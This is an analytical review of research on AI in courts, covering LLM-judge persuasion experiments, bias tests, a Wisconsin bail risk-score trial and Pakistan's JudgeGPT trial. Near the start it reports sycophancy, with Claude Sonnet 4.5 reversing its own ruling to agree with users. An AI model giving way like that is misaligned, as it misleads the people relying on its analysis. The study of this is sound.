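GPT-5 nano did not hold firmly to a view of its own, although it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column of figures. It changed its ruling in 58 per cent of cases when the order changed, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random rulings, so it probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seldom abandoned their first ruling when they saw only the facts and an opposing argument, so their resistance to advocates is more likely to reflect their own analysis.

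Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 55 per cent of cases when the conversation included its first ruling, compared with 11 per cent when it did not. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A judge who argues with such an assistant's answer will often get it to agree with her. She may conclude that she has found a flaw in its reasoning, when almost any competent argument would have had the same effect.

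A stronger advocate may win because it finds a better legal point, which is how hearings are meant to work. That makes it harder to say how much persuasion is too much. To test whether better legal points help an advocate win, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal content does matter. But the margins were mostly small, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent.

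Two law graduates also chose which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the models consistently did, so the models may respond to something that lawyers do not value. Even this is uncertain because the graduates disagreed so often.

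In *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for Irish lawyers, Suttle points out that nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so nobody knows whether they are more or less persuadable than the models. He worries that persuadable models would favour whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. That advantage would shrink if both sides could use the same cheap model to write their arguments, but litigants without lawyers might not know how.

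Keeping the model in an advisory role does not avoid the problem either. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing research and case analysis still shapes what the human decides (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). The judge's own question can also shape the model's answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) found that answers on constitutional questions were highly sensitive to counterarguments and the wording of the prompt. They still see significant potential in these tools if lawyers pay close attention to how each one is used. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) are more critical, arguing in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

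### Evidence order, victims and status

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence matters when its content stays the same. Language models read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating part and one exonerating part, and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which part came last and whether they asked for an interim rating between the two. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. The figures below show how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

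| | No interim rating | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, but GPT-5.2 was much less so, which suggests that results from 2024 models may not apply to current ones. GPT-5.2 is among the newest models in these tests, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a model released in late 2026.

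Instructions helped less than using the newer model. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its rating, made no reliable difference.

The interim rating roughly doubled the effect of order in people. If the same mechanism applies to judge-first order, recording a view could make a judge give the machine's output more weight. But a judge who has heard the whole case knows much more than someone who has read half of it, and experiments on judge-first order have not generally found such an increase.

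Models also respond to facts about people that should not affect the result. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025, with ten runs of each version of a case. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when a prestigious company had discriminated against its employees as when an ordinary company had done so, compared with 3 times as much in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people. But the models rated a woman's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher out of nine when she was the victim of a minor wrong, while people rated it 0.5 points higher.

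With ten runs, a single answer can strongly affect the result. The most biased model in the company test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one added up to only $243 million. Without that single award, the ratio falls from 3.1 to about 1.9. The test is therefore better evidence of the model's instability than of how prestige affects its awards.

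Consistency and bias can also occur together. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports an experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but they showed similar psychological biases. A court that replaced many differently biased jurors with one such model would get more uniform verdicts, all biased in the same direction. Testing for such bias is a large task. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) list 65 characteristics, with 161 possible values, on which to check a model's fairness as a judge.

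### Changing the model

A court that adopts a language model also has to choose which one. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports 158,388 answers from five AI systems to a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. All five had correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract became profitable, so they differed over whether profit was a good enough reason to break it. Asking for advice as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 24 percentage points more likely to recommend breaking the contract and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely.

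Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI, and advising a client is different from judging a dispute. But the moral disagreement behind these answers also divides legal scholars, and judges have to take a side in some contract cases. If every court in a country used the same model, the department that bought it would have settled the disagreement for all of them.

Even that uniformity might not last. Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A court could face the same problem between a trial and a retrial. It could avoid this by using an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers for as long as it liked. However, DeepSeek, the model most easily swayed by a strong advocate in Suttle and Lillis's tests, is open-weight.

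### Whether a judge should be moved by sympathy

Posner and Saran's results have divided readers because indifference to sympathy can look like either fairness or a lack of judgement. People who see it as fairness can point out that sympathy often depends on status, looks or a good lawyer. A legislature that wants mercy in certain cases can write it into the law, where everyone can claim it.

Posner leans the other way. In his lecture he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that language models learn from judges' written opinions, which leave out some of what judges weigh, so a model can imitate how judges justify decisions without learning how they reach them. The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because experience can teach judges bad habits as well as wisdom. Experienced judges are surely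 better than students overall, but the experiment doesn't show whether their response to sympathy was wisdom or a bad habit.

Whether sympathy should affect a ruling depends largely on the reason for it. In sentencing, the law often requires judges to consider remorse or hardship, and a model that ignored them would be making a legal error. In deciding which state's law governs a car accident, a party's likeability should not matter. A better experiment would vary the reason for the sympathy. Some versions of a case could include facts that make the rule defeat its own purpose, and others could merely make the defendant pleasant. Judges' departures from the rule would look like wisdom if they responded only to the first kind of fact, but like bias if they responded equally to both.

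*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how models handle conflicts between a legal rule and a just outcome. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the outcome. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Similar prompts had failed with GPT-4o in Posner and Saran's experiment.

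This counts against letting these models determine outcomes wherever the law expects judges to balance the two, because whoever writes the instructions would in effect decide which consideration wins. It is less of a problem when the models only advise. A judge who is inclined to help a sympathetic litigant can ask what the law requires if she ignores sympathy, and she then needs a rigid answer. She would still have to decide for herself whether the case justifies a departure. She could also ask the model for the just outcome, as long as she did not mistake either answer for a balanced judgement.

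## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin bail court

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, studied commissioners making real bail decisions. It therefore avoided the problems that volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake and that a language model tested alone has no judge to influence. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the Public Safety Assessment printout in about half of their bail hearings and decided the rest without it. The printout changed some of their decisions, but it did not measurably change how often defendants missed court or committed crimes, and there is no clear evidence that it made the decisions more accurate.

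### Odd and even case numbers

The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran the trial with the county. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Staff computed the scores in every case, so the researchers also know what the printout would have recommended when the commissioner did not get one.

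In both groups, the commissioner also had the police affidavit and heard from the lawyers, so the trial measured what the printout adds to an ordinary hearing.

Random assignment mattered because the county was changing other things at the same time. In June 2017 the county stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant, and in May 2018 it introduced compulsory text-message reminders for defendants under supervision, according to Greiner and colleagues. Researchers comparing the years before and after the printout arrived might have mistaken the effect of the reminders for an effect of the printout. In the trial, these changes applied to both groups.

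Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, using only each person's first arrest in that period. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The best-known analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, appeared in a journal later, in September 2025, but uses the same 1,891 interim cases, about 40 per cent of the total. They present it as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result.

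No published report seems to give the number of commissioners who took part. There were at least two. Jason Hanson heard what Greiner and colleagues call the "overwhelming majority" of cases, and Brian Asmus heard Eddie Armstrong's. The trial therefore mostly measures how one man responded to one tool. Its standard errors allow for chance differences between cases, but not for how much the results would vary with a different commissioner.

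### Who got cash bail

The main analysis reduces each hearing to a choice between a signature bond (a promise to return to court, with no money down) and cash bail of any amount. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the court's orders with the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Order | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
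| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 points, from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The printout brought a net one decision in about 18 into line with the recommendation.

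The printout changed which people got cash bail but barely changed how many, so a court that monitored only the overall rate would have missed its effect. The share given cash bail was 25.2 per cent without the printout and 25.6 per cent with it, and each group had 705 signature bonds. With the printout, commissioners imposed cash bail more often in cases where the tool recommended it (52 per cent, against 43 per cent without the printout) and less often where the tool recommended a signature bond (11 per cent, against 15 per cent).

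Commissioners still often overrode the recommendations, and most of their overrides were lenient. When they had the printout, they gave signature bonds to nearly half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

The final data show a similar shift. Danser and colleagues found that, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share getting signature bonds fell from 58 per cent without the printout to 45 per cent with it. The share getting cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 per cent, while the share getting larger amounts hardly changed.

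Greiner and colleagues also report that the types and amounts of bail varied less in the group with the printout, and that this effect was strong and statistically significant. But the trial did not test whether the commissioners had also begun to overlook real differences between cases. Because one commissioner heard most of the cases, the trial also provides little evidence on whether a printout would make different judges agree.

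In the interim data, the printout may have affected men and women differently. Based on the counts Imai and colleagues publish, 79 per cent of women got signature bonds without the printout and 84 per cent with it, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 per cent. The gap between the sexes grew from about 5 points to 12. Only 400 of the arrestees were women, and a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

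### Subtracting what nobody can see

To judge whether the new decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues consider what the arrested person would have done on a signature bond. By this standard, a decision can be wrong in two ways. A failed release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, depending on the outcome studied. Needless cash bail is cash bail for someone who would not have done that on a signature bond.

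Researchers can count failed releases, but the selective labels problem prevents them from counting cases of needless cash bail. The problem remains even if a defendant pays the bail and goes home, because having money at stake may change the defendant's behaviour.

The method avoids the problem by estimating the difference between the two groups' errors instead of the total in either. Let H be the share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Some of them get one (R), and the rest get needless cash bail (N). Because assignment was random, H should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error.

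1. With the printout: R₁ + N₁ = H
2. Without the printout: R₀ + N₀ = H
3. Subtract the second line from the first: N₁ − N₀ = R₀ − R₁

H has disappeared, and everything on the right of the last line is observable. If the court gives signature bonds to more people who turn out to be harmless, it must be giving needless cash bail to fewer. (The journal version prints this step with a sign reversed, but its final formula is correct.)

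Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Without the printout, the judge gives 75 of them signature bonds, of whom 55 behave and 20 do not. With it, the judge also gives 75 signature bonds, but 58 people behave and 17 do not. That is three fewer failed releases. Three more harmless people get signature bonds, so three fewer get needless cash bail, and the printout prevents six errors in total. Nobody knows how many people in each group are harmless, but the difference is six whatever the number. If 70 are harmless, total errors fall from 35 to 29, and if 65 are, they fall from 30 to 24.

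The subtraction works only if the printout affects behaviour solely through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants don't know whether the judge has seen it, but in Dane County the commissioner usually mentioned it aloud in front of the defendant. The printout could also affect behaviour through its default supervision levels, because pretrial staff used their own judgement in the other group. If closer supervision makes people behave better, H differs between the groups and the subtraction counts some of the effect of supervision as an effect of the bail decision.

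### No clear gain from the advice

The method showed no significant change in either kind of error, or in the total, when applied to new crime. The results for missed court dates and violent crime were similar. There was also no significant evidence that the printout helped commissioners choose the right recommendations to override.

Readers can check this roughly from the published counts. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people got a signature bond and committed a new crime, while 494 got one and did not. With it, the numbers were 202 and 503 out of 948. Failed releases fell by 1.1 percentage points and needless cash bail by 0.7, so errors fell by about 1.7 points in total. By the same calculation, errors rose by 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimates differ somewhat because they adjust for the characteristics of each case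 and use updated data, in which 18 per cent of people missed court rather than 29 per cent.

The finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence that the printout had no effect on errors. In the rough calculation, the standard error for new crime is about 3.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall in errors of about nine points to a rise of more than five. The printout changed only about 5.6 per cent of decisions. Even if every one of those would otherwise have been an error, errors would have fallen by about 5.6 points, and the comparison would probably have missed a fall of that size. Adjusting for case characteristics should help a little, but the interim data cannot show whether the advice was useless or was very good but seldom followed by the commissioner.

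Nobody appears to have published the same analysis of the full trial, which has about two and a half times as many cases. The extra cases would cut the standard error to roughly 2.3 points. That would probably be enough to detect the benefit of advice that was nearly always right when it changed a decision, but not a smaller benefit.

The measured effect may also be too small because the tool had some influence on the comparison group. Hanson told the researchers that as he became familiar with the printout, he got better at guessing parts of it in cases where he didn't have one. Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from earlier scores in a similar way.

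### If the tool had decided alone

The trial provides some evidence of what would have happened if the tool alone had set bail, although no group of defendants was treated that way. The tool and the judge have the same error rate in cases where they agree, so only the cases where they disagree matter for comparing them. When the judge had no printout, he or she ordered a signature bond in 195 cases where the tool would have recommended cash bail, and cash bail in 89 cases where the tool would have recommended a signature bond.

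The outcomes of the 195 are known, though the published tables don't show them separately. Suppose 58 of them committed a new crime, the same 30 per cent rate as for everyone on a signature bond. Following the tool would then have corrected 58 failed releases and created 137 cases of needless cash bail. Nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved on signature bonds. In the best case for the tool, all of them would have committed no new crime, and following it would have spared them needless cash bail. Even then, needless cash bail would have risen by 48 cases (137 − 89), though total errors would have fallen by 10. In the worst case, all 89 would have committed a new crime, and total errors would have risen by 168.

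The real results follow this pattern. The tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the judge did. It is unclear whether the tool would have made more errors in total for new crime or missed court dates. Among non-white arrestees, however, its total error rate for new crime was significantly higher than the judge's.

Whether the judge or the tool is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. For new crime, the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a failed release. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found the tool clearly better. A court that considers a failed release three times as bad as needless cash bail would use a ratio of 0.33, at which neither the judge nor the tool was clearly better for any of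 the three outcomes.

The low figure for violent crime is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems. Only about 5 per cent of people were arrested for a violent crime, so if that is the only standard, almost all cash bail is needless and a tool that recommends it for 36 per cent of people is bound to do badly. The recommendation also covered risks other than violent crime.

The comparison tests the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations as much as the scores themselves. The formula recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, while commissioners imposed it on 25 per cent. Raising the cut-offs would have reduced needless cash bail without changing anyone's score. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county considers misconduct very harmful.

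### A language model with the same facts

In a 2025 talk on the trial, Imai headed one slide "PSA is not an AI." To test something closer to what most people mean by AI, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts of each case to Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They instructed it to act as a judge in Dane County, described the risks of releasing people and of jailing them unnecessarily, and asked for a decision with reasons. Llama 3 was much harsher than the commissioners. It imposed more needless cash bail in every group of defendants and made more errors overall.

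This is a fair test of one model with one prompt, but it is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 had to judge whether the risks were "too high", but the prompt didn't define "too high" or include how often people in Dane County missed court or reoffended. Llama 3 also didn't have the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, so the commissioners had much more information. A different prompt might have made it more lenient, and models released since then are far more capable. The same method could test them without a new trial, because it needs only their decisions on the existing cases.

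### When to show the advice and when to follow it

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same approach to look for a rule for when the court should show the printout. They estimated how showing it changes the number of errors at each combination of scores, then looked for the rule that leaves the fewest errors. They considered only simple rules, in which the court shows the printout either above certain scores or below them.

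Deciding when a judge should follow the recommendation is harder, because this requires knowing how people who got cash bail would have behaved without it. The method therefore replaces the judge's decision with the recommendation only where this would reduce errors even if those unseen outcomes were as unfavourable to the tool as the data allow.

For new crime, the rules for when to show the recommendation and when to follow it were nearly the same. The court should do either only when the scores for missed court and new crime are fairly high and the violence flag is present. The flag appeared in only 303 of the 1,891 cases, so the court would not use the recommendation in most cases. Showing it selectively would prevent only about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it, and following it selectively would prevent about 0.4.

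A court would be unwise to adopt these rules, because the estimates probably reflect chance as much as any real pattern in when the advice helps. In the appendix, the best rule of the opposite kind, which shows the printout at lower scores, did almost as well for new crime, preventing an estimated 0.9 errors per 100 cases instead of 1.0. For missed court dates and violent crime, rules of that kind did much better, preventing an estimated 3.2 and 2.3 errors per 100 cases. The researchers also chose each rule using the same cases on which they measured its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

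### Why behaviour did not change

The final data show little sign of an effect on defendants. Danser and colleagues report that 28 per cent of the group with the printout committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent of the other group, a difference probably due to chance. They also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. They offer two explanations and call both their best guess.

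The scores did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. This comparison may understate how well the scores worked, because the high-scoring people who got out were probably lower-risk than those who stayed in jail.

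The other explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the printout changed 5.6 per cent of decisions, and those decisions were spread evenly among defendants, it would have changed the behaviour of fewer than three people in every 1,000. Some would have behaved better and others worse, so the net effect would be even smaller. Even a much better risk score could hardly have reduced crime in this court if all it did was change who got cash bail.

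This also raises doubts about the definition of accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if they would also have misbehaved on cash bail. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, most of the cash bail counted as correct prevented no misbehaviour. They acknowledge the problem and explain that accounting for how each person would behave under both kinds of bail would require stronger assumptions.

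Under the Wisconsin law that Greiner and colleagues describe, a court could set the amount of bail only to make sure that the defendant came back to court. The journal article reports its results for new crime, which commissioners were not supposed to consider when setting the amount. The figures for missed court dates are therefore a better guide to how well commissioners did their job.

### What the county did next

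Hanson believed the printout improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". In December 2019, before there were any results, the researchers asked what he would say if it had no effect on missed court dates, crime or time in jail. He replied, "I'd be astonished." His confidence shows why courts should not rely on judges' own impressions of whether a tool helps.

The county did not wait for the results either. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county's justice council heard the final results in January 2024. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the assessment as a tool that commissioners may use. The trial found no harm, so keeping the assessment is defensible,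 but the county has to pay staff to prepare the printouts.

The Access to Justice Lab has also arranged trials of the same assessment elsewhere, including in two Iowa counties, and plans to report the combined results to Dane County. None appear to have been published yet. The results would help show whether the Dane County findings depend on one commissioner and an unusually strict formula. If other judges follow the advice more often and still make no fewer errors, the scores are more likely to be the problem.

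## A randomised trial of an AI assistant among Pakistan's judges

JudgeGPT, a language model assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, responds only when a judge types a request, so each judge chooses how much of the work to give it. The Dane County printout, by contrast, gave commissioners the same kind of advice in every case that had one. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to different combinations of assistant and training. Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, but the size of that gain is less certain than it appears from the published figures, and nobody checked whether the rulings were right.

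Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82 per cent of them in trial courts.

### How JudgeGPT answers a request

When a judge types a request, the software picks search terms and looks for them in a library of 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes, split into passages of about two pages. It attaches the ten best matches to the request, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. The model also receives hidden instructions to cite only the cases supplied to it.

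The search ranks passages by how well their words match the search terms, so the results depend on how a judge words the request. One judge asked for precedents for dismissing an injunction application. A search on those words will probably find dismissals, and the judge has to think to ask for rulings that granted an injunction. The footnotes show that a case exists and what the passage says, but not whether the search missed a more important ruling.

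Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, notes that the researchers do not report how often the assistant invents law. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, argues in the article that a tool that searches for and verifies sources would do more to prevent invented citations than a cleverer model would.

### Two draws

The paper describes a random assignment of judges to three groups. The design that Mehmood and colleagues registered in October 2024 shows two separate draws, one among the 979 judges who signed up by February 2024 and another among the 580 who signed up later.

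| Batch | Judges | Draw | What they received | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | First | Assistant and targeted training | Early 2024 |
| 2 | 492 | First | The same | September 2024 |
| 3 | 218 | Second | The same | Early 2025 |
| 4a | 180 | Second | Assistant and generic training | Early 2025 |
| 4b | 182 | Second | Generic training only | Early 2025 |

The trial randomly assigned early volunteers to batch 1 or 2, and late volunteers to batch 3, 4a or 4b. The split between early and late volunteers was not random, and the late ones used online legal resources less and were less confident in their legal research. Most of the paper's comparisons between the two courses are between all 1,197 judges with targeted training and the small later batches, so they partly compare early volunteers with late ones.

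This affects some of the results. Across all batches, the assistant with targeted training raised the share of judges who said they often used generative AI by 14 percentage points (standard error 5). In the second draw alone, the rise was 7.7 points with targeted training and 6.8 with generic training, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

### What the course changed

Both groups of judges with access had the same software. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered technology and law but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

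After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and judges with generic training fewer than 50, roughly a fourfold difference. Some of the difference came from homework, because the targeted course had five assignments that required AI. Judges on that course also got technical support. But the gap kept widening after the lectures ended, so homework can't explain all of it. The paper does not report platform use for batch 3 alone, which would give the fairest comparison.

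Most judges did not keep using JudgeGPT. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 account holders logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did, and the number of prompts had fallen by 88 per cent. Judges may have moved to other chatbots. Even in the group without JudgeGPT, 55 per cent said in the follow-up survey that they used generative AI at least weekly. For the later batches, the trial therefore compared a specialised assistant with whatever judges could find for themselves, rather than with no AI.

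Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the chat logs of 805 judges, which show what the judges delegated to the assistant. The figures below are averages across judges.

| Request | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Explain the law in general terms | 40% |
| Improve text the judge had written | 17% |
| Write new text | 15% |
| Find statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Say how a particular case should be decided | 8% |
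| Summarise or answer questions about a supplied document | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

In a separate classification by purpose, 18 per cent of conversations involved what the paper calls substantive delegation, in which the judge supplied little beyond the facts and left the decision, the reasoning or the drafting to the assistant. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

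Targeted training led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions. A judge can check a grammar correction against her own sentence, but checking an answer about what the law is may require the research she was trying to avoid. The training taught this distinction, and judges seem to have acted on it.

Summarising is less clearly a safe use. A judge in the trial told the magazine that he or she now asks JudgeGPT for the crux of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it. The judge can check whether the crux is right only by reading those pages. The researchers class summarising as well suited to language models, which may be true on average, but when a judge relies on a summary, the assistant determines which facts and reasons the judge sees.

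According to Telkom University, training encouraged judges to decide first and ask only for the text, and it lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. A lower proportion can still mean more delegation if judges make more requests, so a court that cares about who decides should track both the proportion and the number. For example, if 30 per cent of a judge's 50 requests hand over a decision or its reasoning, she does so 15 times. If training halves that proportion but she then makes 200 requests, the total rises to 30.

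The course in this trial changed which tasks judges gave to the AI without any change to the software, an effect designers usually expect from the screen design. The course combined warnings, practice and support, so nobody knows which mattered most. ARY News' *AI to be used in Pakistani courts* (2026) reports that national guidelines issued that April include a promise of specialised training for judges and court staff. A general course on technology would technically meet that promise, but the trial suggests that it would do much less than the trial's course to change how judges use the tool.

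### From individual judges to district totals

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who were in batch 1. They tested whether output rose more from 2021–2023 to 2024 in districts with a higher share.

They estimate that a district with the median share of its judges in batch 1, 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,201. The standard error is about 120 cases, which gives a range of roughly 5.5 to 7.1 per cent.

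The real uncertainty is wider, because chance decided only part of each district's share of judges in batch 1. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, eight judges sign up and four are drawn for batch 1. In the other, two sign up and one is drawn. Half of those who signed up were drawn in each district, but the shares are 20 and 5 per cent. If a new chief judge in the first district had encouraged colleagues both to sign up and to clear old cases, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include the result of that encouragement. Adjusting for the share of judges who signed up would deal with this, but the published analysis adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies instead.

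Batch 2 adds to the problem. Its judges came from the same pool of volunteers and started training in September 2024, so districts with many batch 1 judges also tended to have many batch 2 judges using the assistant by the end of the year, and the analysis does not count them. However, the researchers found no significant relationship between a district's share and its characteristics before the trial, and little sign that output was already diverging.

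The paper's summary table lists a maximum of 48 and a standard deviation of 4.9 for the share of trained judges, but a share cannot exceed 1, and the text gives the standard deviation as 0.20. If the analysis used the table's values, a few extreme districts could dominate the result. The estimate did stay positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. But when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, the estimate was only 1.9 times its standard error, compared with 15 times in the main analysis.

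The year 2024 was also unusual, with courts across Pakistan closing 50 per cent more cases than in 2023 and 82 per cent more criminal cases. When the analysis separates case types, most of the gain is in criminal cases. Whatever caused the national surge could be mistaken for an effect of JudgeGPT if it happened to be stronger where more judges had trained.

By the researchers' calculation, the estimate implies that a trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. Between March and August 2024, when nearly all users were in batch 1, the average account sent about 27 prompts a month. Each prompt would have to produce more than one extra resolved case, which is hard to believe unless the course made judges faster in other ways or they were also using other chatbots. The much-quoted saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent is based on the same figure and leaves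 out the labour of building and supporting the tool.

Before the trial, the researchers asked judges how many cases they had decided in the previous month. A more direct test would have been to ask batches 1 and 2 again in the summer of 2024, while batch 2 was still waiting. The random draw would have made the two groups comparable. Judging by the spread of the earlier answers, a true gain of 38.5 cases would have been more than four times the standard error. The paper reports no such comparison.

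The output figures cannot show what training added either, because batches 4a and 4b started in 2025, after the court records end. The Decoder reports that most of the gains disappear without targeted training, but this is an inference from how much judges used the assistant. Nobody has measured how many cases judges resolved without the training.

I think output probably rose, though the trial doesn't establish by how much. A count of resolved cases also gives a murder trial the same weight as a minor dispute, so judges can raise the count by taking easy cases first.

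### Appeals and graded prose

Faster courts are no improvement if they get more cases wrong. Mehmood and colleagues had no direct measure of whether rulings were correct, so they used appeals and features of the written rulings. The table shows the estimated effects of the assistant with targeted training.

| Measure | Usual level | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, with 20% of judges trained | 19.4 | −0.17 | 0.10 |
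| Text classed as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| References to statutes and precedents per ruling | 7.4 | −2.9 | 3.1 |
| Later ruling preferred to earlier one | 42% | +16.9 points | 8.8 points |

In Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026), the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warns that AI could have this effect. The small fall in appeals is some evidence that JudgeGPT did not often cause glaring errors in 2024, since such errors should have led to more appeals. These appeals are the ones heard within the district courts by a different judge. Decisions by the higher courts to overturn rulings would be more informative, but they can take years.

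Subtler mistakes might not show up in the appeal rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and losing parties appeal against 10 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the right ones. That makes 19 appeals, close to the real rate. Now suppose the assistant increases the number of wrong rulings to 120, but its fluent reasons convince more losing parties, who appeal against only 8 per cent of the wrong ones. Appeals fall to about 18, although errors have risen by a fifth. A court could detect this by having senior judges review a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

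To measure writing quality, the trial collected rulings from before and after the judges' course, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose the better written of an earlier and a later ruling by the same judge. It chose the later ruling 59 per cent of the time for judges with the assistant and targeted training, and 42 per cent of the time for judges without the assistant. Part of the gap arises because the comparison group's later rulings were chosen less often than their earlier ones. The difference is a little less than twice its standard error and is based on 259 judges.

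Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model therefore matches a lawyer's opinion of a text about as often as another lawyer does. But GPT-5-mini is an OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model may have helped to write the rulings it graded. It could favour that model's style even though it mostly agrees with the lawyers. The researchers could check this by reporting how often the lawyers preferred the later rulings in each group.

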